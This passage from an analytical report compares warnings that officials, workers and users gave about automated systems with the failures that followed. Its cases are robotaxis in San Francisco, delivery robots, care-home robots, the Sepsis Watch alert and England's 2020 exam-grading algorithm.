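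A natural remedy is to show people what has already gone wrong. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists several failures that companies repeated years after similar ones elsewhere had made the news. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Microsoft's chatbot learned hate speech from users in 2016, and four years later a South Korean company's chatbot insulted gay and disabled people. Feffer and colleagues think such failures recur largely because developers don't know about the earlier ones.

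In an 80-minute university class, each student browsed ten incidents in the database, picked one and worked out who was responsible and who was harmed. Teams then looked for a recent incident that the database lacked and submitted it. Afterwards, students had a better sense of how frequent and severe the harms are and felt more urgency about preventing them. The exercise did not test whether they could predict the failures of a system they had never seen.

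In the formula, a database can raise p above zero. If nobody in a care home has ever used a robot, they may all be unaware of a failure that someone in another town has already seen. They can learn about it by reading about that town's robot, but not by inviting more colleagues. But a database can't raise p for a failure that hasn't happened anywhere yet.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that automatically matches new products to recorded incidents. It holds 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a user describes a new product, the tool shows the five incidents closest to it in technology, setting and users, and writes a short scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it returned a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products have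 little in common, but both store private information that strangers could see.

Twenty-one people who knew AI well, mostly students and researchers, diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities the researchers asked about. They also tended to agree that they now considered a broader range of risks (an average of 4.24 out of 5). One participant who had begun with technical risks added ethics and governance. Another said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents gave reasons for it.

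This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the tool widens people's imagination. Tang and colleagues had no comparison group, so participants might have improved their diagrams just as much with another hour of thinking. No one besides the participants judged the plans, and people who have just read about five vivid incidents may well feel they are thinking more broadly when they are thinking mainly about those five.

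There are good reasons to expect some narrowing. Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that even well-researched checklists can limit what people imagine, because they are general and hide their writers' assumptions. The 2025 follow-up to the news scenarios similarly criticises official risk assessments for working mostly from known impacts and making little allowance for unknown ones. A tool that ranks incidents by similarity also favours the familiar, and AI products are changing quickly. Autonomous agents made up 1 per cent of the products that Tang and colleagues collected up to October 2024, and 18 per cent of those they added over the next twenty months. Most of what could go wrong with an agent that spends money or sends messages by itself is unlikely to appear in older cases about chatbots that could only converse.

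Tang and colleagues did test their tool on these newer products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, compared the tool's suggestions with those of a simpler text search and chose the tool's in 85.3 per cent of cases. But GPT-4o had also rated the examples that the tool learned from, so the two may apply the same standard of relevance. A relevant incident also isn't necessarily a correct prediction, and nobody checked whether the products later failed in the ways the tool had suggested.

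The order of the steps probably matters a good deal. Participants drew their own diagram before they saw any incidents, so the incidents could add to their ideas but not replace them. Participants also learned from incidents that didn't fit. One participant pointed out that a privacy case would not apply to a company that already had its customers' informed consent. That would show the company how much depended on consent, and it could then make consent a requirement.

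## Robotaxis in San Francisco: the city's warnings and the failures that followed

San Francisco's transport agencies have sent state regulators dated comments on driverless taxis since 2020, so anyone can check what the city wrote before each failure and what it added afterwards. This removes much of the hindsight that makes predictions hard to score. The failures are well documented because they happened on public streets and led to hearings, suspended permits and an investigation.

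However, most of the filings are arguments by officials who wanted stricter rules. The regulators held some workshops and hearings, but the record is mainly evidence of what affected people could foresee. It is much weaker evidence of what a workshop would have elicited from them.

San Francisco could only argue its case, because California leaves decisions about robotaxis to two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The city's filings came mainly from SFMTA, the agency that runs its streets and buses, and SFCTA, its transport planning authority. They wrote most about Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

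### Warnings before wide driverless service

In autumn 2020 the Commission proposed rules that would let companies charge for driverless rides. SFMTA and SFCTA's *Opening Comments* (2020) asked for three main changes: a goal of equal service for people with disabilities, fuller data from the companies, and an environmental review.

The agencies based the first demand on what had happened with ride-hailing. The Commission had let companies such as Uber and Lyft start without requiring them to carry wheelchair users, and seven years later the companies were still struggling to add accessible cars. Reasoning from people's experience of similar technologies is the method the British biotechnology commission recommended for unknown unknowns. It worked well here, since the Commission still did not require wheelchair-accessible service when it let Cruise expand in 2023. But the agencies were predicting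 how companies and regulators would behave, which did not depend on anything the cars might do.

The agencies had also suggested that a company should show some progress towards the Commission's goals before receiving a deployment permit, although it could charge fares earlier, during the pilot programme. The Commission rejected this idea in its proposal.

By spring 2022, Cruise was running cars with nobody inside on the streets at night, and officials could write about what they had seen. The city's filing of 19 May, San Francisco (2022), describes three incidents from the previous month. In one, police stopped a car that was driving without headlights. In another, a car stopped next to a crew repairing a rail signal and blocked the junction for about five minutes, and the workers had no way to contact Cruise.

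In the most serious incident, a Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to a large fire. The engine needed to use the opposite lane to pass a rubbish truck, but the car stopped in that lane, leaving no other way through. A human driver would have reversed, but the car didn't move, and the engine couldn't pass until the truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. The city concluded that stopping is not always the right way to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a driverless car should enter when it can't carry on.

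Officials also watched 75 videos of Cruise rides, which showed at least 85 stops for passengers, and found none at the kerb. They expected this to endanger other road users if the fleet grew. They warned that the draft permit would in effect allow an unlimited number of cars, and that unusual behaviour would be more likely to kill or seriously injure someone with a much larger fleet. The concerns in this filing therefore came partly from watching the cars and partly from imagining many more of them.

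The Commission granted the permit in June 2022. It covered 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., outside the busiest part of the city.

### Ninety-two stops and an approval without conditions

Six months later, Cruise asked to run at all hours throughout San Francisco, with 100 cars at first and as many as it liked after that. The city objected in SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023). It had received reports of 92 unplanned stops in traffic between 29 May and 31 December 2022, about three a week. In 15 per cent of them, several Cruise cars had stopped together.

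One evening in September, five cars blocked Mission Street in both directions and held up a bus carrying 45 people for at least 13 minutes. A week later, a car nearly hit a tram and then stood across both tracks for seven minutes. At fires, one car had driven over a hose that firefighters were using, and in January 2023 a crew had to smash another car's front window to stop it from reaching their hoses.

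SFMTA wrote that "no one anticipated the kind of street obstructions" people were now reporting. This slightly understates the city's foresight, since it had described the blocked fire engine the previous May. But five cars closing a street is a different problem from one car blocking an engine, and nothing in the earlier comments suggests that officials expected cars to stop in groups. In December, officials also learned of a new problem. On three occasions, emergency crews had rushed to a passenger who had not responded to Cruise's remote staff, and found the passenger asleep.

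SFMTA asked the Commission to collect data on every unplanned stop and to keep new service out of the city centre and rush hour until a company had run for several months without significant disruption. It also wanted the fleet to grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars, a precaution officials could request without knowing what new effects a larger service might have.

At the Commission's June 2023 workshop on data, an outside expert, Steven Shladover, proposed that companies report every time a car asks a human for help, according to SFMTA and SFCTA's *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023). The companies objected to new reporting. Cruise called the existing data more than sufficient, and all three companies that commented cited the cost or difficulty of collecting more. The city replied that its own buses had recorded abrupt braking and sharp turns on video since 2009. Shladover's proposal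 is one of the few ideas in the record that definitely came out of a workshop, and it concerned requests for human help, the part of the system that failed two and a half years later.

Commissioners heard from the fire department on 7 August 2023, and the city's later request for a rehearing recounts the evidence (San Francisco, 2023). Fire crews had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in a year, and the number had risen sharply since March. Officials explained that firefighters could direct a car only through its company's remote staff, whom they had to reach by phone or through the car's window. Most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls, and the fire chief said they could not attend to a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw".

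Cruise testified that its staff took 14 minutes on average to reach a car they had to retrieve. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later described the problem as "a 15-minute traffic delay" set against a massive public benefit. A delay of that length can be serious for people who depend on the street. The fire chief had pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute, and SFMTA had calculated that one 15-minute delay in the city's main rail tunnel can cause two and a half hours of further congestion.

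Three days after the hearing, the Commission approved the expansion with no limit on the number of cars and no new duty to report stops. San Francisco quotes the following arguments from each side.

| Argument for approval | The city's reply |
|---|---|
| The companies meet the rules we set in 2020. | Nobody had seen these hazards when you wrote the rules. |
| How the cars behave on the road is the DMV's business. | You also have a legal duty to protect public safety. |
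| Cruise has reported only five collisions and no injuries. | Collisions don't include blocked fire engines. |
| The city has only anecdotes. | The companies don't have to report these stops, so anecdotes are all anyone can have. |

The last reply is the strongest. The Commission had acknowledged its concern about "potential risks, known and unknown", but then turned down the data that might have revealed some of the unknown ones. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma wanted to delay the vote and find out why the incidents were happening. Commissioner Darcie Houck asked staff to return in three months with options for limiting the fleet.

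The next day, ten Cruise cars stalled in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise first blamed a music festival several miles away for overloading the mobile network, then a pedestrian. Within days another Cruise car drove into wet concrete, and on 17 August one collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

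### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the vote, a Cruise car with nobody inside ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash second by second from an investigation that Cruise paid for. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

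| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car has a green light and keeps accelerating, because its software predicts that she will be out of the way in time. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, unable to go further because of oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her in that lane at almost 22 mph. |
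| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, apart from brief detections. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over to the side of the road. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). |

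Engineers had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, and the software wrongly classed this frontal collision as a side impact. The car sent a request to Cruise's remote staff, but it began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could answer. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

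Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum.

No filing from the city appears to have described a car moving off with somebody underneath it. The closest remark, from May 2022, was that stopping is not always safe, but it concerned a car that stood still when it should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise car's error. The city's warning about serious injuries on a larger scale matches the harm only in the most general way.

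The city may have contributed to the mechanism unintentionally. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed such a quick pull-over in response to complaints about blocked lanes. This is a guess, since the published investigation gives no such reason. If it is right, Cruise had acted on one of the city's main concerns, and the new behaviour caused a harm that the old one would not have. A requirement to clear the lane quickly is reasonable, but it needs an exception for when a person is under the car.

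Cruise did not foresee how its car would behave, though it could have. Its staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, because vehicles do throw pedestrians into other lanes, and he thinks a standard hazard analysis should have covered nearby crashes. The pull-over seems even easier to foresee. An engineer who knew that the car would move after some collisions could have asked what would happen if somebody were trapped, without having to imagine the earlier collision with the Nissan.

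The fire department probably had the knowledge that Cruise lacked. When its crews arrived, responders asked the remote staff to immobilise the car so that they could free the woman safely. If someone had asked firefighters a year earlier what a car must never do after hitting a person, they might well have said, without knowing anything about the software, that it must not move until somebody has looked underneath. But the 2023 hearing was about cars that got in firefighters' way, so they had little reason to mention this.

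The city's proposed limits on fleet size might not have prevented the crash either. The DMV had already capped the fleet at 150 cars at night, which was close to the first steps SFMTA had suggested. A smaller fleet makes a rare failure less likely on any given night, but each car still has the same fault.

Cruise showed officials a video the next day without mentioning the dragging. Koopman reports that the city's emergency officials noticed the dragging and asked questions, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. The state officials, who had that power, appear to have missed it. The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, after reviewing the full video.

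### The blackout of December 2025

Waymo kept its permits and grew. On 18 December 2025, SFMTA (2025) sent the DMV comments on draft state rules. One complaint was that the draft set no time limit for remote staff to respond when a car signals for help. A car might wait in the road for 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the company might not have to report it as immobilised.

Two days later, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. According to SFCTA's account of a hearing in March 2026, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

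Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains how this happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but with so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

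A fleet can go from normal service to gridlock without any car breaking down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars share ten remote helpers who take 30 seconds per answer, so together they can give 20 answers a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the helpers receive about eight requests a minute. Now suppose the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help again after ten minutes of driving. At 20 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 50 minutes, so it drives for ten minutes and then blocks the road for 40. At any moment, about 800 cars are standing still.

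This is emergent behaviour, like the pile of floating robots in the harbour. An engineer could test one car at a dark junction all day and find no fault. The number of remote staff per car is unknown because Waymo declined to disclose it at the hearing.

SFMTA's December letter raised the slow replies, partly as a gap in the reporting rules, but did not mention a power cut or a sudden surge in requests as possible causes of overload. An appendix lists disaster planning among the subjects the city had no time to address because the DMV had allowed only two weeks for comments. In a letter that June, SFMTA (2025) had also noted that the draft did not limit how many cars one remote driver could handle.

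San Francisco had identified the trigger more than two years earlier, in a September 2023 filing about Cruise. After the North Beach incident, the city argued that if a music festival could disable Cruise's cars, regulators should consider what a disaster would do. It described hundreds or thousands of disabled cars on streets that people needed for an evacuation, and warned that driverless cars must be able to work through power cuts, traffic-light failures and mobile network failures. The city submitted a similar filing about Waymo the same day.

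That filing was less accurate about the mechanism. It mostly dealt with cars losing their connection to remote staff, whereas Waymo's staff had too many requests. But it did mention too few remote staff as one possible reason why cars were stalling in groups. Together, the two filings contained nearly everything needed to predict what happened in the blackout. The city had written both of them, 27 months apart, whereas in the care home the explanation for the 3 a.m. reminder was split between an engineer and a night carer.

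Waymo was better placed than the city to put them together, since it knew how many helpers it had and how often its cars requested help. If regulators had adopted Shladover's proposal in 2023, they too would have had figures on the requests, and could have asked what would happen if the number rose tenfold.

Koopman suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a person's confirmation before it moves, which would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. During the blackout, however, Waymo's cars did wait for confirmation, and an ambulance could not get past. Whether it is safer to stop or to move depends on whether someone is under the car and whether the car is blocking someone behind it. A rule that requires a car to wait for confirmation therefore also needs a limit on how long the person may take to respond.

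### New rules and new failures in 2026

The DMV approved its new rules on 28 April 2026. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. It must also submit a structured argument that the cars are safe.

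Several other changes address complaints the city had made since 2022. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report a wider range of data, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

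The blackout had little influence on these rules, since the 30-second limit comes from a state law that the city was already discussing in June 2025. The limit also helps firefighters who are trying to reach the company, but does not help a car that is waiting for assistance from the company.

More failures followed on 4 July, when Waymo cars added to the gridlock after a fireworks show that drew over 100,000 people. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for new standards for big events and emergencies. In his letter, Lurie mentioned reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews had not worked properly, and asked for proof that the cars could handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Bryant Walker Smith,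 a law professor, told the station that the gridlock was a warning sign, but that just removing the cars would not be a lasting solution, because a hospital technician may need a ride on the same night.

In August the Commission let Waymo expand to Sacramento, much of Southern California and the rest of the Bay Area (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would grow gradually.

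The DMV then banned Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents. Three cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, although nobody was hurt. On another freeway, a car had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

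Both incidents resemble problems San Francisco had reported. In 2023 the city told the Commission that Cruise cars were driving into construction zones where city employees were working. In the December 2025 letter, SFMTA wrote that driverless cars often pulled around police motorcyclists and traffic officers who were trying to close a lane. When police escorted dignitaries, they had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to keep it still.

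### Concerns and failures compared

The table compares the city's main concerns with the failures that followed. "Seen" means that officials had already watched cars do something similar.

| What the city wrote | Later failure | Harm | Mechanism | Trigger | Adopted before the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: Without a duty from the start, companies will leave out wheelchair users. (Reasoned from ride-hailing) | 2023: Cruise may expand without accessible cars. | Match | Match | Does not apply | No |
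| May 2022: Stopping is not always safe. (Seen) | October 2023: A Cruise car drags a pedestrian. | Only in general terms | No | No | Perhaps, as a rule to clear the lane |
| January 2023: Cars stop in groups and block streets. (Seen) | August 2023: Ten Cruise cars stall in North Beach. | Match | Unclear, as Cruise changed its explanation | No | No |
| 2023: Cars drive into construction zones. (Seen) | 2026: Waymo cars enter a closed freeway. | Match | No | No | In part, but earlier restrictions on Waymo had failed |
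| September 2023: A power cut could leave hundreds of cars in the road. (Reasoned from North Beach) | December 2025: The blackout | Match | In part | Match | No |
| December 2025: Nobody has to answer a car within a set time. (Reasoned from the draft rules) | December 2025: The blackout | Match | In part | No | No, with only two days to act |
| December 2025: Cars pull around officers closing a lane. (Seen) | 2026: A Waymo car tries to pass officers holding back traffic. | Match | Match | Match | In part, as police can now cite the company |

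The city was best at predicting harm, because its employees are the people the cars obstruct. It was worse at predicting what would cause it, since only the companies can see why a car behaves as it does. For example, Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* explains that some Waymo cars entered construction lanes because the software prioritized avoiding other hazards. A road worker who sees a car coming through the cones can't tell that this is the reason.

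Four of the seven concerns came from watching the cars, and the other three extended something officials already knew. The warning about power cuts, the most imaginative in the record, started from ten stalled cars and a music festival. A workshop held before there were cars to observe would probably have produced something like the 2020 comments, which were useful but dealt with access, data and the environment. This is a reason to ask people again once a few machines are running, as Winfield and colleagues propose for swarms.

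The table makes the city's warnings look more complete than they were, because it starts from the city's own concerns. Waymo had issued six recalls by the time of an earlier freeway suspension in 2026. Roads & Bridges reports that they covered flooded roads, stopped school buses, and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, among other problems. None of these was among the city's main warnings.

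### False alarms and crash rates

Nobody appears to have counted the warnings in the filings that did not come true, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Some warnings may qualify. In 2023 San Francisco explained that a car driving over a fire hose could sweep firefighters off their feet, but the incident it cites damaged equipment during a drill and injured nobody. In 2025 SFMTA asked whether police would have to extradite remote drivers from other countries after a crash. No such case seems to have occurred. Both concerns were reasonable, and guarding against either would take little effort.

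Other warnings were never fairly tested. Vogt had told investors that San Francisco could absorb several thousand driverless cars, and the city expected a fleet of that size to cause far more disruption, but Cruise lost its permits before it could build one.

The companies' best argument is that the city used the wrong measure. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's figures, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. It also summarises a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If Waymo's figures are right, a regulator who holds back the fleet to keep streets clear will also allow some injuries that the cars would have prevented, and the city's filings do little to weigh those injuries against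 the disruption.

The figures come from Waymo, but its cars have driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries. They have covered 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, according to a California State Assembly document. Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare that researchers usually count them per 100 million miles.

Crash rates also leave out most of what the city complained about. A car can delay an ambulance by 40 minutes without crashing. SFMTA pointed out in January 2023 that some crashes may be missing too. If a robotaxi stops in a cycle lane and a cyclist swerves around it into the path of another car, the collision may never appear in the robotaxi's record because the robotaxi hit nobody.

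## Five other deployments: what was said beforehand and what went wrong

San Francisco's officials predicted harms better than causes, and made most of their predictions after they had watched the cars. They were one group writing about one technology. Five other deployments offer some evidence of whether the same holds elsewhere: delivery robots on pavements, robots in a care home, a hospital alert for sepsis, the algorithm that graded England's exams in 2020, and ChatGPT. For each, this section covers who was asked and when, what they said, what failed, and whether the concern matched the failure in its harm, mechanism or trigger.

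The records vary greatly in quality. England's exam regulator published a long analysis of people's comments three months before it issued any grades. There seems to be no record from before the robots arrived at the care home, so that case allows only a weaker comparison.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Starship Technologies makes knee-high, four-wheeled robots that deliver food. In the summer of 2019 they appeared around the University of Pittsburgh, usually with a handler a few feet behind, and by October they were travelling alone. On 21 October Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a robot on the kerb ramp ahead of her. *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019) reports her explanation that the robots wait on the ramp before crossing, which leaves a wheelchair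 user no way onto the pavement. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, and the university paused the trial that day.

No published record appears to show that anyone consulted wheelchair users before the trial. The closest thing to a warning came from Alisa Grishman, who also uses a wheelchair and said that a robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier the same month (The Spoon, *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*). Ackerman says in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (RealClearPolicy, 2019) that the encounter "wasn't unexpected", but she wrote this a month afterwards, when hindsight may have influenced her. She also says she had expected a face-off on a narrow pavement, which matches the harm, but it happened in a more dangerous place.

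City officials had objected to such robots earlier, though in San Francisco rather than Pittsburgh. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) links to a December 2017 report about a ban on delivery robots there. The ban shows that officials were worried, but we would need their reasons to know whether they had thought of kerb ramps.

It is fairer to treat the October 2019 complaints as the warning and look at what came later. Starship arranged to meet the city, the university and a local accessibility programme that November (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*). According to Axios, the company changed its software, and the university resumed the tests, then declared the service operational in January. That response was much faster than any San Francisco got from the robotaxi companies.

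Girma (2020), a disability advocate with a guide dog, describes hoping that a delivery robot in her path would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed put. *Delivery Robots Are Invading LA Sidewalks* (Barrientos), a trade site article and a weak source, describes new barriers for wheelchair users and people with impaired vision in dozens of Los Angeles neighbourhoods. The Pittsburgh complaints involved the same harm as these later cases and largely the same mechanism, since in each a robot stood where somebody needed to pass.

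Wheelchair users could also have told the companies where the robots themselves would fail. Streetsblog's *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022) reports on trials in several American cities. In Pittsburgh, cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept another company's robots out of a key neighbourhood. In Detroit, robots struggled with a wide road that had a short walk signal and an inaccessible median. Some in San Jose tipped over. Wheelchair users in these cities already know which pavements are cracked and which ramps are missing, so a company that had travelled the route with one would have learned much of this in an afternoon, without either having to predict anything about the software.

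### Robots in a Japanese care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, observing how staff worked before and after three robots were introduced. Hug lifted residents, Paro was a robotic seal for cuddling, and Pepper was a humanoid. In the interview *Relatives and Robots* (Wright and Danely), Wright describes the attempts to introduce them as failures, and none of the three remained in the home.

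The robots failed largely because they created work for staff. He writes in his book, in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them during use, and put them away.

Nobody appears to have published what the home's staff or residents said before the robots came, but *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven workshop sessions held around Britain in 2022, after Wright's fieldwork but before his book came out. Older people, carers and health professionals discussed daily life using personas, invented people with typical needs. The researchers then invented six robots based on what they had heard, including one that helps people climb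 stairs and one that dusts hard-to-reach places, and asked what participants liked and disliked about them. The workshops can show whether people who probably had little experience of care robots think of the same kinds of trouble that arose in Japan, though they can't count as a forecast of what happened there.

| Work the robots created in Japan | What came up in the British workshops | Match |
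|---|---|---|
| Moving them around and storing them | Older people had moved to smaller homes and worried about space. | Yes |
| Maintaining and cleaning them | Robots should need little maintenance, and repairs should be easy to get. | Yes |
| Starting and operating them | People struggle most with setting up new technology. | In part |
| Explaining them repeatedly to residents | Instructions should suit each person's accessibility needs. | In part |
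| Watching them constantly during use | Robots may monitor people, if the monitoring suits the person's needs. | No |

The last row contrasts participants' discussion of how closely a robot should watch a frail person with what happened in Japan, where staff had to watch the robot.

The participants were thinking mostly about their own homes, where whoever owns a robot also looks after it. People described as carers accounted for only five of the 61 attendances across the seven sessions. This may explain one of the final requirements, that a design should encourage people to care for the robot so that they feel responsible for its upkeep. Some participants were happy for a robotic pet to need a little attention. That may give somebody who lives alone a reason to get up in the morning, but a carer on a busy shift has to look after the seal as well as the residents.

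Workshops like these often take place too late. *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* observes that developers usually consult users only after securing funding and making their first design decisions. Its own researchers started earlier, asking 20 disabled people in 2020 and 2021 what would make a robot useful. One group held a philosophical discussion, one built models from Lego, and one used a standard product design method. All three groups mentioned that their abilities change from day to day. A designer who had never lived with such a condition might easily build a robot for someone's average day. The groups were small, but who took part seems to have mattered more than the method in bringing up this concern.

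One care home may also be unusual. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that robots in Japanese nursing homes were associated with some extra jobs and fewer problems with staff turnover. The underlying study, described in VoxEU's *Robots and labour in the service sector*, used 2017 data on about 860 homes. The extra jobs fit Wright's account, since robots that need tending may require more staff. The finding on turnover is harder to reconcile with it, and suggests that robots made the work more bearable in some homes. A survey of jobs and a study of tasks measure different things, so I wouldn't conclude from either that care robots generally help or fail.

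### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection. Doctors can treat it if they recognise it early, but this is often difficult. In November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that checks emergency patients for early signs of sepsis.

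Duke did much of what the previous sections recommend. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built the tool and wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), include hospital doctors as well as engineers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project while it was under way. Around the time of the launch, she warned in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) that excitement about AI diverts attention from the mundane practical matters that shape whether people adopt a tool.

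Sepsis Watch alerted the hospital's rapid response nurses, who passed the warnings on to doctors. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the tool had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm". PS News explains that the tool also upset the hospital's usual order, because nurses were now bringing doctors a machine's assessments of the doctors' own patients.

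The nurses solved this themselves by developing new ways of working and, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes, using what they knew about the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" and found that the nurses did most of it, though such work often goes unseen and undervalued. Elish co-authored the Duke team's paper, so she knew the project well and was not a complete outsider.

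Elish's warning matches the harm only in general terms, because Elish identified the right area but not who would have to do what. There seems to be no published list of the nurses' own concerns from before the launch, though it would not have been hard to get one. An analyst could have asked a doctor, "A nurse rings to say the computer has flagged your patient for sepsis. What do you say?" Most doctors would probably have asked why, and the team would have known that the nurses needed an answer.

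Sepsis Watch succeeded in the sense that it was still in use when WIRED wrote about it, though that doesn't show it saved lives. Both Sepsis Watch and the care home robots gave staff work that nobody had planned. The nurses at Duke took on this work and the tool stayed in use, but the robots in Japan were more trouble than they were worth. Neither case is likely to appear in an incident database, because extra work isn't an incident.

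### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams. It directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to have grades calculated instead and to keep the national spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual had advised holding the exams with social distancing and offered calculated grades only as a third choice.

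The public had two weeks in April to comment on the plan. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) counts 12,623 responses, mainly from parents and teachers. Only 943, about one in 13, came from pupils in year 11 or above, the group with the most at stake.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the calculation worked:

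1. For each subject, a school submitted the grade it thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils.
2. A model predicted how many of each grade the school should receive. It used the school's past results in the subject, and adjusted for any difference between this year's pupils and earlier ones in their previous exams.
3. Pupils then received those grades in rank order.

Suppose no chemistry pupil at a school has got higher than a B in recent years, and this year's class of 20 had earlier exam results similar to those of previous classes. The model predicts a top grade of B, so the top-ranked pupil gets a B, even if every teacher expected an A*. For groups of fewer than 15 pupils, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades, which tended to be generous.

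Respondents saw much of this coming.

| Comment in April 2020 | What happened in August | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher worried that pupils who would have excelled would suffer for "poor performance of their predecessors". | Some high achievers at weak schools got grades far below their teachers' estimates. | Harm and mechanism |
| A university doubted that the method could deal with talented pupils who were "outliers in their centres". | The same | Harm and mechanism |
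| An exam board warned that a gap between schools' estimates and the final results could bring appeals, criticism and a loss of confidence. | The gap caused a public outcry, and Ofqual withdrew the grades. | Harm and trigger |

But these comments came from a minority. Of those asked, 54 per cent agreed that relying mainly on schools' past results was likely to be fairest for all pupils and 33 per cent disagreed, so an official who looked only at the percentages would have gone ahead.

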